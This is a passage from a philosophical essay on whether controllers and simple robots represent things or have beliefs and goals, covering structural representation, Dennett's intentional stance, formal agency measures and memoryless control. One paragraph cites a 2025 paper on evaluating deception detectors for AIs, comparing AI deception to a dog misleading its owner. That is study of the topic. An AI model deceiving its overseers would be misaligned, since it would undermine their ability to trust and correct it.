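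Requiring decoupling also has an odd consequence for perception. While you look at a cup, it keeps affecting your eyes, so your visual state isn't decoupled from it, and you would represent the cup only when you look away. Defenders usually answer that a state need only be *capable* of guiding behaviour in the thing's absence. This solves the problem for people, who can remember the cup, but then whether a perceptual state counts as a representation depends on whether the creature has a memory that can use it later.

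### Resembling what it represents

Ramsey thought that some theories of the mind do posit internal states that serve as representations, because these states work like parts of a map, which someone can use to work out a route before following it. He called such a state an *S-representation*, where S stands for "structure" or "simulation". Sharing the structure of something isn't enough to represent it. Driftwood on a beach may happen to lie in the pattern of a route to a nearby lake, but it becomes a map only when someone uses it as one.

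How a map is used also settles what it is about. A rat's internal map of a maze may match the layout of countless other things, but the rat is using it to get through that maze, so its success depends on how well the map matches the maze. In *Structural Representations* (2017), Pawel Gladziejewski and Marcin Milkowski argued that this dependence is causal and that we can test for it. If we change how well the internal structure matches the world, the system should succeed more or less often. They thought this distinguished structural representations from mere detectors.

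We can run this test on Robot C. Suppose it has driven three metres east and four metres north, and an engineer adds one to the number for metres east. The robot then drives four metres west and four metres south, and stops one metre west of its station. If she adds two, it stops two metres west. The robot misses its station by the same distance that the total is off from its actual position, so the match between the total and the position explains how the robot gets home.

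Robot A's signal has only two states, on and off, which correspond to blue being ahead or not. This is a structural match only in the most trivial sense, and the firing pin's states match its circumstances equally well.

But a detector need not have only two states. In *Representations Gone Mental* (2014), Alex Morgan argued that there is no distinction between structural representations and receptors once both are properly defined. In a thermometer, for example, a higher column goes with a higher temperature, so the order of the heights matches the order of the temperatures. Morgan thought people saw a distinction because they were tacitly thinking of the mental models we use to remember or imagine things, which involve much more than a match in structure. He accepted that plants may have structural representations and concluded that such representations aren't distinctively mental. Jonny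 Nirshberg and Lawrence Shapiro reached a similar conclusion about the distinction in *Structural and Indicator Representations* (2021), subtitled "a difference in degree, not kind".

Watt's governor supports them. Once the arms have lifted, every increase in the engine's speed produces a matching increase in the angle at which they settle, and the governor works because of this. If a stop kept the arms from rising above 60 degrees, the governor could not reduce the steam further at higher speeds. By this standard, van Gelder's example of control without representation does better than Robot A, whose program discards everything about the blue value except whether it is over the threshold.

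Gladziejewski and Milkowski could reply that the governor's angle matches only one quantity, whereas an interesting map captures many relations at once. That is true, but this is a difference of degree. The governor's angle follows one quantity, and Robot C's total follows two. Toto's map captured many more relations, so it could supply a route that the robot had never taken in full. Nothing in this series marks where representation begins. Maps like Toto's still matter, because they let a machine use relations between places to solve a new problem, which no threshold detector can do.

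Tonneau thought that even the maps might fail Ramsey's test. A paper map represents a town because people use it that way. Nobody inside the rat reads its map, and if we invent a little reader, we have to explain how the reader understands it. Tonneau concluded that we should do without internal representations of any kind. Ramsey answers that a system can exploit the match between a model and the world without any part of the system understanding that they match, as Robot C does when it steers by its total. But if that counts as use, it is harder to insist that the governor's valve doesn't use the angle.

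### Errors that the robot could detect

In *Robots and Representations*, Mark Bickhard argued that a state is a representation *for* a system only if it can be true or false for that system. He therefore required that the system be able to detect its own errors, which he thought most theories of representation had left out. Wu later used a similar condition against simple detectors, but Bickhard also explained how to build a robot that meets his requirement.

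The robot needs to anticipate the results of its own actions. Before it acts, it sets up one pointer to the routine it might run and another to the internal state it should be in afterward. If it runs the routine and ends up in a different state, the anticipation was false. The robot can detect this by comparing two of its own states, without already having a representation of the outside world. Bickhard thought such anticipations would help in choosing between actions. A frog that sees a fly and the shadow of a hawk at once can compare the expected results of snapping and of jumping into the water. He also thought they make learning possible: "Only anticipations can be falsified; therefore only anticipations can be learned."

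The governor fails this test, although it constantly corrects the engine's speed. The difference between the actual speed and the right speed is an error in the engine. The governor makes no prediction of what the speed will be after it moves the valve, so nothing in it can turn out to be false. The three robots fail too. Robot C drives its five metres and stops, whether or not it has reached the station.

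An engineer could easily change this by programming Robot A to take a second camera reading after each shot and register an error if the blue value hasn't fallen below the threshold. In the hologram room the value stays high, so the robot would register an error every time. But if the robot shoots a yellow box while its camera has the colour-inverting lens on, the box is destroyed, the value falls below the threshold, and the robot registers no error.

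So the modified robot would detect its error with the hologram but not with the lens. A teleosemanticist would say this is backwards, because the lens is the clearer case of misrepresentation. Bickhard would say that the modified robot never represented blue boxes and only anticipated that a low reading would follow a shot, which was correct with the lens on. He thought that creatures such as flatworms don't represent the sources of their sensory inputs either. In his view, even to a human infant, a toy block is just a stable pattern of things the infant can do, such as chewing it, dropping it and turning it over to see the other side again.

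This makes Bickhard's theory consistent, but it places the content far from where most people expected to find it. The theory also can't require a system to detect every error, because someone who eats a poisonous mushroom believing it is harmless may die without finding out that the belief was false. Bickhard requires only that the error be *potentially* detectable, which seems reasonable but leaves open how good the system's checks have to be.

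Toto, which had no symbolic labels in a planner's sense, had already met his condition by checking its predictions about landmarks.

### Where the verdicts change

| Test | Watt's governor | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks a distant property while the stimulation changes (Burge) | no | no | no | unclear |
| Guides behaviour towards something absent (Haugeland) | no | no | yes, for ten seconds | yes |
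| Can try out a movement without making it (Clark and Grush) | no | no | no | no |
| Succeeds because its structure matches the world (Gladziejewski and Milkowski) | yes, for one quantity | only trivially | only trivially | yes, for two quantities |
| Can detect its own error (Bickhard) | no | no | no | no |

Robot A has the weakest claim in every row. Anyone who thinks its signal represents blue has to rely on the signal's function, as teleosemanticists do, and reject all five tests as conditions on representation. Of the four devices, only Robot C has a good claim under both Haugeland's condition and the structural test, because it stores two numbers.

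The tests check for different abilities, most of which an engineer could add to a robot separately, so they don't form a single scale from less to more representational. The governor does better than Robot B on structure but worse on decoupling, and one extra camera reading would let Robot A pass Bickhard's test while Robot C still failed it. Philosophers who agree on exactly how Robot B works can therefore still disagree about whether it represents the ball behind the cupboard, because they disagree about which ability the word "represent" should refer to.

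## The intentional stance: beliefs and goals as useful descriptions

In most of the theories so far, whether a machine has representations depends on its parts. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) began instead with the behaviour of the whole machine. He asked how well we can predict what it does by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He thought that if these predictions are good enough, the machine really does have beliefs and desires.

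### Three ways to predict

Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do, which he called stances. In the *physical stance*, we use what we know about a thing's materials and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. In the *design stance*, we assume that a thing will work as it was designed to. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. But if someone pumped the clock full of liquid helium, it might not work as designed, and we would have to return to the physical stance.

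When we take the *intentional stance* toward a system, we treat it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want. Then we predict that it will act in a way that would get it what it wants if those beliefs were true. We normally assume it has true beliefs about anything that matters to it and that it has had a chance to notice. A false belief needs a special explanation, such as an illusion or a lie.

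These predictions are often inexact. A chess player usually can't predict her opponent's exact move, but she can rule out most of the legal ones because only half a dozen or so are reasonable.

Dennett held that a true believer is simply a system whose behaviour is "reliably and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance. He thought language misleads us into picturing beliefs as sentences stored in the head. On his account, an agent could have beliefs without any symbolic labels.

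### Thermostats and light switches

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, ascribed three possible beliefs to a thermostat: that the room is too cold, that it is too hot and that it is all right. He distinguished between whether an ascription is legitimate and whether it is useful. It is legitimate if it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person, and useful if it helps us understand, predict, repair or improve the machine. He thought ascriptions were easiest to make for simple machines that we fully understand, but most useful for machines whose structure we know little about.

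Dennett would grant a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs, but he doubted they were about temperature. The same mechanism could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if connected to different equipment. At most, then, the thermostat believes that some A is too F or too G. Suppose we give it an eye that can spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do and makes it more natural to say that its beliefs are about heat and this particular room.

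Robot A's rule is as easy to move to another job as the thermostat's. If an engineer connected the threshold test to a microphone instead of the camera, and to a lamp instead of the laser, the lamp would come on when somebody clapped.

Yoav Shoham's *Agent-Oriented Programming* (1993), which proposed writing software in terms of beliefs and commitments, gives an even simpler example, a light switch described as a very cooperative agent. In this description, the switch can pass current whenever it likes, but does so only when it believes we want it to, and we tell it what we want by flicking it. Shoham thought the description was coherent but gained us nothing, because we already have a simpler description of how a switch works.

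### Patterns in the dots

If beliefs depend on what is useful for prediction, they may seem to depend on how clever the predictor is. Dennett took up a version of this objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians can predict everything people do by calculating the movements of particles. They would not need to treat us as believers, just as an engineer does not need to treat a thermostat as one.

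Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing a fact about the world. Suppose they predict every finger movement of a stockbroker who is telephoning an order for 500 shares in General Motors. Many other movements and sounds, even by other people, would have had the same effect on the market, and the Martians would not see what these have in common. Whether the intentional stance works is an objective matter, even though we can choose whether to take it.

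Dennett (1991) made this more precise in *Real Patterns*, using rows of printed dots. In each of ten rows of ninety dots, groups of ten black dots alternate with groups of ten white ones, and some dots are then changed at random. If nine of the 900 dots are wrong, stating the rule and listing the nine exceptions is still much shorter than listing every dot, but if half are wrong, the rule saves nothing. Dennett held that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, whether or not anybody has thought of that description.

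His other main example was John Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules turn the squares of a grid on and off. One group of five squares, called a glider, reappears one square further along the diagonal every four steps. Someone who knows this can predict that, if nothing gets in its way, the glider will have moved 100 squares after 400 steps, without calculating what happens to each square. In principle, one could build a chess computer out of such patterns. An observer who recognised the computer could predict much of what would happen on the grid by looking for good chess moves.

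Dennett compared beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is an abstract point rather than a physical part of the chair, but it helps us predict when the chair will tip over. He contrasted it with a point he made up, the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. That point is equally abstract, but nobody has a reason to care where it is.

He also accepted that two people might reasonably prefer different descriptions of the same data, either a simple one with many exceptions or a more complicated but more accurate one. "It wants to destroy blue things" could be a simple description of Robot A that has some exceptions, but the robot's program is just as simple and has no exceptions.

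### If Robot A wanted to destroy blue things

In a room with ordinary blue boxes, the two descriptions lead to the same predictions. They come apart in less ordinary situations.

| Situation | What we would expect if it wanted to destroy blue things | What the program makes it do |
|---|---|---|
| A blue box comes into view | It fires | It fires |
| It visits the hologram for the tenth time | It has learned that firing there is useless, and moves on | It fires |
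| A blue ball rolls behind a cupboard | It goes to look for the ball | It carries on as before |
| Someone starts to fit the colour-inverting lens | It resists | It does nothing, unless the person is wearing blue |
| It sees a yellow box through the lens | It fires, because the box looks blue | It fires |

The last row shows that the description can sometimes work even in an odd situation. If the robot has no way of knowing about the lens, we can say that it falsely believes the yellow box is blue, and correctly predict that it will shoot.

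We could try to save the description in the other rows in the same way, by saying that the robot immediately forgets each visit to the hologram, stops believing in anything that leaves its view, and doesn't know what a lens does. But we would only know to add these limitations because we had read the program. Once we had added them all, the robot's only desire would be to fire whenever the blue value was above the threshold, which restates the program as a desire.

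Robot C does better, because if we say that it wants to get back to its charging station, we can predict which way it will set off from almost anywhere. If somebody has moved it two metres, we can add that it is mistaken about where it is and predict where it will end up. But when it arrives at the wrong place, Robot C just stops, whereas an animal would start searching for its home.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses the same kind of comparison for a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining gets it outside. If it keeps whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, that is some evidence for the second, simpler explanation. The hologram is a similar test for Robot A.

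### Why the lectern is not a believer

Dennett knew that his account might attribute beliefs and goals to too many things. He told his audience that the lectern in front of him could be described as a perfectly rational agent that believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there, and so kept still. But we already knew that the lectern would stay where it was, and we chose its beliefs and desires to fit, so the description gave us no new predictions.

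In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993) proposed a stricter rule than usefulness. His *unity condition* allows us to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires only if they unify episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, one kind of stimulus always produces one kind of movement, so there is no reason to mention a desire for food. There would be a reason if the creature responded to many kinds of stimulus with many kinds of movement, and all we could find in common was that each movement was likely to get it food.

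On Bennett's rule, Robot A has no beliefs or desires, because a high blue value always produces a shot. Robot C comes closer to meeting the rule, because its journeys vary in direction and distance but normally end at the station. But the journeys also share a mechanism, since the robot always drives until it has cancelled out its running total. Bennett could therefore still say that we don't need to attribute a desire to the robot.

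### Measuring the advantage

Measuring how much we gain from the intentional stance would be better than arguing about examples. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed a way to do this in *Agents and Devices*. They called a system a device if we describe it by how its inputs produce its outputs, and an agent if we describe it by what it is trying to achieve. The same system can be described both ways, so they calculated which description better explained its behavior.

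Let *M*_d be the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over a set of possible devices, and *M*_g its probability averaged over a set of possible agents. If we start out thinking that the two kinds of explanation are equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*_g / (*M*_g + *M*_d)

In their experiment, a triangle moved around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons. The possible devices chose a direction based on the last move and what was in the square ahead. With 24 combinations of the two and four directions to choose from, there are about 280 trillion fixed rules. The possible agents each wanted to reach one of the balloons and usually took the best step towards it.

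When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the calculated odds were more than 200 million to one in favour of a device. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were over 900 to one in favour of an agent. It was still classified as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon rather than the minimum of 36. A triangle that followed the walls was classified as a device.

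We can use the same method on Robot A, with made-up numbers. Suppose that on each repeat visit to the hologram, the chance of a shot is 90 per cent under the device description and 30 per cent under the agent description, because an agent would probably have learned by now. Each shot then triples the odds in favour of the device description, so five shots multiply them by 3⁵, or 243. Shots at real boxes would hardly change the odds, since both descriptions lead us to expect them.

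The results depend heavily on which agents and devices are on the lists. All four goals in the experiment were balloons, so the calculation did not include the possibility that the triangle following the walls wanted to avoid them. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. It looked like a device at first, but like an agent once Orseau and colleagues added agents that could change their goals.

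Measuring simplicity by length alone also has a problem. A program can contain a goal and a method for working out the best way to reach it. That program is itself a device, so every agent has a device description that is at most a fixed amount longer than its agent description. Orseau and colleagues suggested also counting the program's running time, which would make such a device count as much more complex.

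Their most interesting example of a reactive agent is the policy network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network can play at a high level without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of it would be mostly an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. If that is right, a reactive system can be an agent by Dennett's criterion. Robot A fails the criterion because its rule is so simple that we don't need a shorter description.

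### A goal for every behaviour

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) asked which systems we can consistently treat as pursuing a goal, leaving aside whether doing so is worthwhile. They imagined a theorist who knows a system's *policy*, π, which specifies how the system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs.

The theorist then makes up an environment, with a rule for what counts as success in it. McGregor and colleagues called the combination a *teleo-environment*, ε. It doesn't have to resemble the system's real surroundings, because it stands for what the system supposedly believes and wants. The theorist may attribute ε to the system if no other policy would have a better chance of succeeding at least once:

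P(success | π, ε) ≥ P(success | π′, ε) for every policy π′

Every system passes this test for some ε. For example, if success in ε is certain whatever the system does, every policy is equally good.

A stricter test requires π to be the only best policy. McGregor and colleagues proved that the systems that pass it are exactly the deterministic ones, which always respond the same way to the same sequence of inputs. For any such system, the theorist can invent an environment in which a single different move would permanently prevent success. Robot A would then believe that it can succeed only by firing exactly when the blue value is over the threshold. A system that sometimes chooses at random can't pass, because at least one fixed way of making those choices would do just as well.

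This is why they doubt that agents and non-agents differ in principle. If being an agent just means doing the best thing for some goal, any deterministic behaviour qualifies, so there is no special behaviour to test for. The companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), says that its results call into question the kind of distinction that Orseau and colleagues wanted to draw.

The Bayesian comparison can still be useful despite the theorem. Orseau and colleagues already accepted that every system can be described both as a device and as having goals. The goal invented for Robot A is at least as complicated as its program, so it gains no advantage over the device description if we count complicated goals as less likely. But the theorem shows how much the comparison depends on this preference for simple goals. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't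 yet determine which of the permitted attributions is better. They suspect that the answer involves the limits on what real agents can remember and compute.

They also found that the beliefs we attribute in this way can be strange. Suppose a system's first step has a 90 per cent chance of succeeding. If it succeeds, the system ends up in room X, and if it fails, in room Y. The system can't tell the rooms apart. From then on, succeeding requires action A in X and action B in Y. If the system only needs to succeed once, it should choose B, because in X it has already succeeded. It therefore acts as if it were sure it was in Y, although an observer with the same information would think X nine times as likely. The belief we attribute to the system about the room partly reflects its goal.

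Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something is an agent always depends on the observer's choices, including where to draw its boundary and which goals to count as meaningful. We could treat Robot A's colour-inverting lens as part of its surroundings or as part of the robot. If the lens is part of the robot, the robot shoots yellow things. We also have to decide whether adapting means giving different outputs for different inputs, which a reactive rule does, or changing the rule itself, which it never does.

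Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. The choice is close for a thermostat, since "keep the room near 20 degrees" is about as simple as the rule for switching the heating on. But anyone who wants to predict correctly what Robot A will do in the hologram room has a good reason to prefer the program.

Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, suggested treating the success of the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than as the definition of agency. He compared it to a driving licence, which is a good sign that somebody can drive but isn't the ability itself. This avoids making agency depend on the observer, but we then need some other account of what agency is.

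### Original, derived and as-if

John Searle thought this approach confused a way of speaking with a fact about minds. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), he compared three statements. If I say I am thirsty, I report a state that is about drinking in its own right, and so has *intrinsic* or original intentionality. If I say a French sentence means "I am thirsty", the sentence's intentionality is *derived*, like that of a planner's labels. If I say my lawn is thirsty, I mean only that it behaves in some ways as if it were. Searle didn't count this *as-if intentionality* as a kind of intentionality. He argued that if it were, everything would have a mind, since even water running downhill behaves as if it wanted to reach the bottom.

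On this view, "Robot A wants to destroy blue things" is like the remark about the lawn, and any meaning in the robot's program is derived, like the meaning of the French sentence.

Dennett argued in *The Intentional Stance* (1987) that our intentionality is no more original than a machine's. He described an American drinks machine that enters a certain state when someone inserts a quarter. If its owner moves it to Panama, where a local coin has the same size and weight, the same state comes to indicate that coin instead. Which coin the state is about depends on what people use the machine for, not on anything inside it. Dennett thought we are in the same position, except that natural selection designed us.

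Bennett agreed that what an animal believes depends on its relations to its surroundings, but he saw no reason to bring in its evolutionary past. People were explaining one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires long before anyone had thought of natural selection. Bennett focused instead on how the animal behaves, and would behave, in different environments.

If Dennett is right that all intentionality is derived, that removes one reason for treating Robot A differently from a person. It doesn't show that Robot A has beliefs, and the robot's behaviour with the hologram is still a good reason to treat the two differently.

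### Beliefs as dispositions

According to a related group of theories, called *dispositionalism*, to believe something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. Robert Stalnaker's version defines belief and desire in terms of each other. Someone wants P if they are inclined to do things that would help make P happen, supposing their beliefs are right. They believe P if they are inclined to do things that would help get them what they want, supposing P is the case and the rest of their beliefs are right too.

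In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) point out that this doesn't require any particular internal structure. They argue that on theories like Stalnaker's, a simple program that learns from rewards could have beliefs, provided it responds to changes in its environment in ways that help it achieve its goals. Eric Schwitzgebel's theory is more demanding because it also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences. On his view, an unconscious machine with the right behaviour would be a borderline case of belief.

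Defining beliefs and desires together brings back the problem of the lectern. We can attribute to Robot A either a desire to destroy blue things and a false belief about the hologram, or a desire to fire at blue light and no false beliefs. Its dispositions are the same either way. A dispositionalist therefore also needs a reason to prefer one pair to another, or to say that neither applies.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the answer could matter morally, because on all the major theories of wellbeing, wellbeing depends partly on mental states. On one such theory, someone's life goes better when more of their desires are satisfied. Their main case is the *language agent*, which combines a large language model with stored records of its observations, plans and goals. One such agent, in a simulated town, had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents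 and asked what activities they would like. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think such systems may already have wellbeing, even if the systems aren't conscious, but they don't claim to have proved it.

The same reasoning might seem to apply to a much simpler learning program. If it has desires, and satisfying desires is enough for wellbeing, then things can go well or badly for it. Many people would take this conclusion as a reason to think that the dispositional theory's conditions for desire are too easy to meet. Even someone who accepts the conclusion needn't worry about Robot A unless they can show that its firing at blue light involves a desire.

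## What a controller without memory cannot do

Robot A needs no memory to shoot at whatever is in view, but many jobs depend on things an agent can't currently perceive.

### Jigsaws and tea trays

In his reply to Brooks, Kirsh asked how far an agent could get just by reacting. He called an activity *situation-determined* if what the agent can perceive at each moment is enough to tell a good move from a bad one. A jigsaw puzzle is situation-determined because whether a piece fits a gap depends only on their shapes. Several pieces may be playable at once, but putting one in the right place never makes it harder to place another, so the player doesn't need to think ahead. If five pieces look as though they might fit, trying one helps to show which corner matters.

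Making tea for guests is only partly like this. Pouring and stirring may be, but the host also has to put out enough cups for everyone and arrange the tray so that nothing falls off on the way to the parlour. Kirsh listed other activities that depend on more than the agent can currently perceive, including predicting what other people will do, taking precautions against future dangers, following advice, working out how many sheets of paper a parcel needs, and much of ordinary conversation.

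Kirsh thought that such activities require *concepts*. In his sense, an agent with the concept *red* can recognise what a red apple and red paint have in common, and can consider whether something else might be red too. He preferred to ask about concepts rather than representations because Brooks's robots had many signals that covaried with things around them. If covariation were enough for representation, Brooks already accepted representations. Kirsh allowed that a system might have concepts without passing anything like a symbol from one part to another.

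Part of his case was about perception. Suppose a robot drives into a dead end and has to go back the way it came. It now passes every landmark from the other side, so a stored picture of the front of a cupboard won't match what its camera shows. It needs a record of the cupboard that doesn't depend on where the robot was when it made the record.

A similar problem arises when a robot has to apply a skill to a new object. If it picks up Coke cans by looking for a red streak and a shiny circle, it can't pick up a coffee cup, although the movement is much the same. The two objects match only if they are described without the colour and the shine.

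Kirsh also thought that an agent needs concepts to recover when its rules fail. A radio repairer who has tried the standard fixes reasons about what could be causing the fault. A robot that falls back on a simpler behaviour whenever something goes wrong has only a few things to try. The same failure may need different fixes on different occasions, so the robot can't choose the right one from the failure alone.

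These arguments often depend on the difficulty of seeing how an agent could do something without concepts, and a later designer may find a way. For instance, a neural network can learn from examples which features cans and cups share, though it may form something like Kirsh's concepts in the process. Kirsh also inferred rather quickly that an agent needs concepts to deal with absent things. Robot C stores two numbers that let it return to a charging station that is out of range, though it has no concept of a station. Kirsh accepted that machines with a few internal states could prepare for a simple future, but he thought they would become unreliable once the future could branch in many ways.

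In *Doing Without Representing?* (1994), Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio called the difficult cases *representation-hungry*. These are tasks that concern things that are absent or don't exist, or things that are alike only in an abstract respect. Planning next summer's holiday concerns something absent. Rescuing everything valuable from a burning house concerns things that are alike only in their value, because a ring, a violin and a stamp album have no colour, shape or smell in common. They thought that sceptics' favourite machines, such as Watt's governor, showed little about minds in general, because the machines' tasks weren't representation-hungry.

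### A table with a billion rows

Even when everything relevant is in view, a memoryless controller might be too big to build. Marcel Schoppers proposed giving an agent a *universal plan*, which specifies an action for every situation the agent might be in. The agent looks up its current situation in the plan, acts, and repeats the process. Ginsberg (1989) argued in *Universal Planning* that the plan would generally have to grow exponentially with the complexity of the agent's surroundings.

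An agent with *n* yes-or-no sensors can receive 2ⁿ combinations of readings, and the table needs a row for each. Ten sensors give 1,024 rows, and 30 give about a billion. A modern computer could store a billion rows, but each added sensor doubles the number, and 100 sensors give about 10³⁰.

No short program can replace most of these tables. Suppose there are only two actions. Each of the table's 2ⁿ rows can contain either, so there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ possible tables, and writing one out takes 2ⁿ bits. There are only 2ᵇ possible programs of *b* bits. If the program is even 20 bits shorter than the table, there is only one program for every million or so tables. Ginsberg concluded that an agent needs to do some reasoning at the time of acting.

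Chapman replied that the same argument would make vision impossible, because the number of possible images is exponential in the number of pixels. The counting argument assumes an arbitrary table, which is not what real tasks require. For example, if Robot A's camera had 10,000 pixels, each either blue or not, the full table would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ rows, a number with more than 3,000 digits. The robot's program produces the same outputs as the table using an average and a threshold.

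Ginsberg had suggested that a universal plan could not cope with the "fruitcake problem", which is to stack lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Chapman answered with Blockhead, a program he wrote in a day. It copies any stack of blocks, using Pengi's method of placing markers on parts of an image. His example had 45 blocks, which can be arranged in about 10⁵⁶ ways. Blockhead's central circuit had 152 logic gates and acted correctly in every arrangement.

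Blockhead starts by putting a marker on the bottom block of the stack it has to copy. If that block has an E on it, the program puts a second marker on another E and a third on the top of that E's pile. If the second and third markers are in different places, something is on top of the E, so Blockhead moves the top block to the table and checks again. Once the E is clear, Blockhead adds it to the new stack and moves the first marker up one block. When the first marker is over empty space, the copy is complete. Blockhead never registers which blocks were on top of the E, because they all go on the table. A planner with a formula for every block would distinguish an enormous number of situations that call for the same action.

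Chapman was right that a huge number of possible situations doesn't require a huge controller. But Blockhead isn't memoryless, since its first marker tracks how far the copying has got. Chapman said Pengi wasn't reactive either, because its markers could make it act differently on identical sensor readings. It still counts as reactive in the looser sense that allows a very small internal state. He also cited John Tsotsos's result that vision without stored state, and without limits on the possible inputs, would need a circuit that grows exponentially with the number of pixels. With a little state, the growth is only linear. So Chapman's reply defends small controllers with some memory better than it defends controllers with none.

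Blockhead also needs to see the stack while copying it. If somebody took that stack away after one look, the program would have no record of the remaining letters. Chapman accepted that many tasks require making and using plans, and that Pengi's design was not good at solving problems. Ginsberg may therefore be right that agents often need to think before they act, but the counting argument doesn't establish when, because it doesn't show which tasks lack the structure that Blockhead exploited.

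In Blockhead's task, memory mainly saves computation. If the camera's view included all the blocks, the image would show how much of the copy was finished, so a large enough lookup table could in principle specify every move from the current image. But when the information a robot needs is no longer in view, even an infinitely large table cannot replace memory.

### One bit in a corridor

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor towards a T-junction. Near the start, it passes a light that is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Its goal is down the arm on the same side as the light. When the robot reaches the junction, the light is out of range, and the junction looks the same in both cases.

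At the junction the observation is always the same, so a memoryless robot always turns the same way and is right half the time. Choosing at random doesn't help. If the robot turns left with probability *p*, its chance of success is

½ × *p* + ½ × (1 − *p*) = ½

whatever *p* is. More sensors of the same kind wouldn't improve matters, and neither would a faster processor.

One stored bit solves the problem. The robot starts with the bit set to "right", changes it to "left" if it sees a light on the left, and turns whichever way the bit indicates. In a larger maze with *N* equally likely cues, each requiring a different turn, a robot with *m* distinguishable internal states, where *m* is no larger than *N*, can succeed at most *m*/*N* of the time. With eight corridors, a robot with one bit can choose the correct corridor at most a quarter of the time, and it needs three bits to succeed always.

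In *Evolving Internal Memory for T-Maze Tasks in Noisy Environments*, Kim evolved controllers for a simulated robot in a maze of this kind. The robot had to drive straight ahead until it reached the junction. Controllers with no memory succeeded 50 per cent of the time, and two internal states, or one bit, were enough for a perfect score. Extra memory could also lower the score. One three-state controller evolved without sensor noise fell from a perfect score to about 88 per cent when Kim added noise, because flickering readings pushed it into the wrong state.

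Kim then put two lights in the corridor. When the correct turn depended on the light nearer the junction, two states were still enough, because the robot could overwrite what it had stored about the earlier light. When the turn depended on the light nearer the start, the robot needed three states: no light seen yet, first light seen on the left, and first light seen on the right. When the turn depended on the arrangement of both lights, the robot needed four states, or only three if the controller could adjust the brightness at which its sensors registered a light. The amount of memory a robot needs therefore depends on its sensors as well as its task.

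### Keeping the bit in the robot's position

Kim's robots needed internal memory partly because they couldn't steer in the corridor. Ziemke and Thieme, in *Neuromodulation of Reactive Sensorimotor Mappings as a Short-Term Memory Mechanism*, let their simulated robot move freely. Its neural network could have stored a memory by changing its own connection strengths during a run, but in the simplest maze the evolved network never changed them. If the light was on the left, the robot followed the left wall round the corner to the goal. If the light was on the right, it carried on until it faced the far wall of the junction and then turned right.

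A rule without memory can do this. Suppose the corridor is a metre wide and the robot is 20 centimetres wide. When the robot sees a light, it steers towards the light's side until it is 10 centimetres from the wall. After that, it stays close to whichever wall is nearer. If the light was on the left, the robot now has 10 centimetres of space on its left and 70 on its right. It can drift almost 30 centimetres towards the middle and the rule will still bring it back to the left wall. At the end of the corridor, the left corner is nearer, so the robot follows it round.

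This doesn't contradict the proof, which assumed that the junction looks the same in both cases. To succeed every time, a robot's observation or internal state must differ depending on where the light was. In Kim's robots the internal state differs, while in the wall-hugging robot the observation differs, because the robot has moved to a place from which the junction looks different. Its position replaces the stored bit and is just as vulnerable to interference. If somebody pushed the robot across the corridor after it had passed the light, it would turn the wrong way, as a robot with a stored bit would if somebody flipped the bit.

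A robot can also rely partly on its controller and partly on its position. In one of Ziemke and Thieme's harder mazes, the robot passed two lights before the first junction. If it saw a light on the left, its network changed its connection strengths once, and the robot began to cross the corridor diagonally. The angle at which it met the far wall depended on where it had started to cross, and it used that angle to choose its turn. Robot B similarly relies on both its switch and the angle of its steering.

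### Leaving the memory in the surroundings

An agent can also use objects around it as a memory, as Herbert used the can in its hand. Kirsh pointed out that human explorers mark their trails, and that many animals can tell by scent whether they have visited a spot before. With marks like these, an explorer can follow the rule "go to the first landmark you haven't visited" without remembering any landmarks.

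Agre and Horswill, in *Lifeworld Analysis*, used the term *externalized state* for information about a task that an agent can get by looking at its surroundings instead of remembering it. A cook who can see broken eggs in a bowl doesn't need to remember breaking them. Versions of their program Toast kept track of a task by following different conventions about where to put objects or what condition to leave them in.

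They also described how hospitals deal with sterility, which nobody can see. Staff treat a tongue depressor as clean if it is wrapped in paper and dirty if it is in the bin. Clean instruments have no shape or colour in common, so finding them sounds like a representation-hungry task. Yet a robot could do it with a very simple rule about paper wrappers, provided that people who understood infection had set up the system and kept to it. Brooks had complained that artificial intelligence researchers did the abstraction for their programs, and here hospital staff do it for the robot.

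This kind of memory works only if the marks stay where the agent leaves them and the agent comes across them when it needs them. Kirsh noted that marking a trail is impractical in some places, and he thought an explorer there would need some internal record of the scene.

### When an observer expects an internal state

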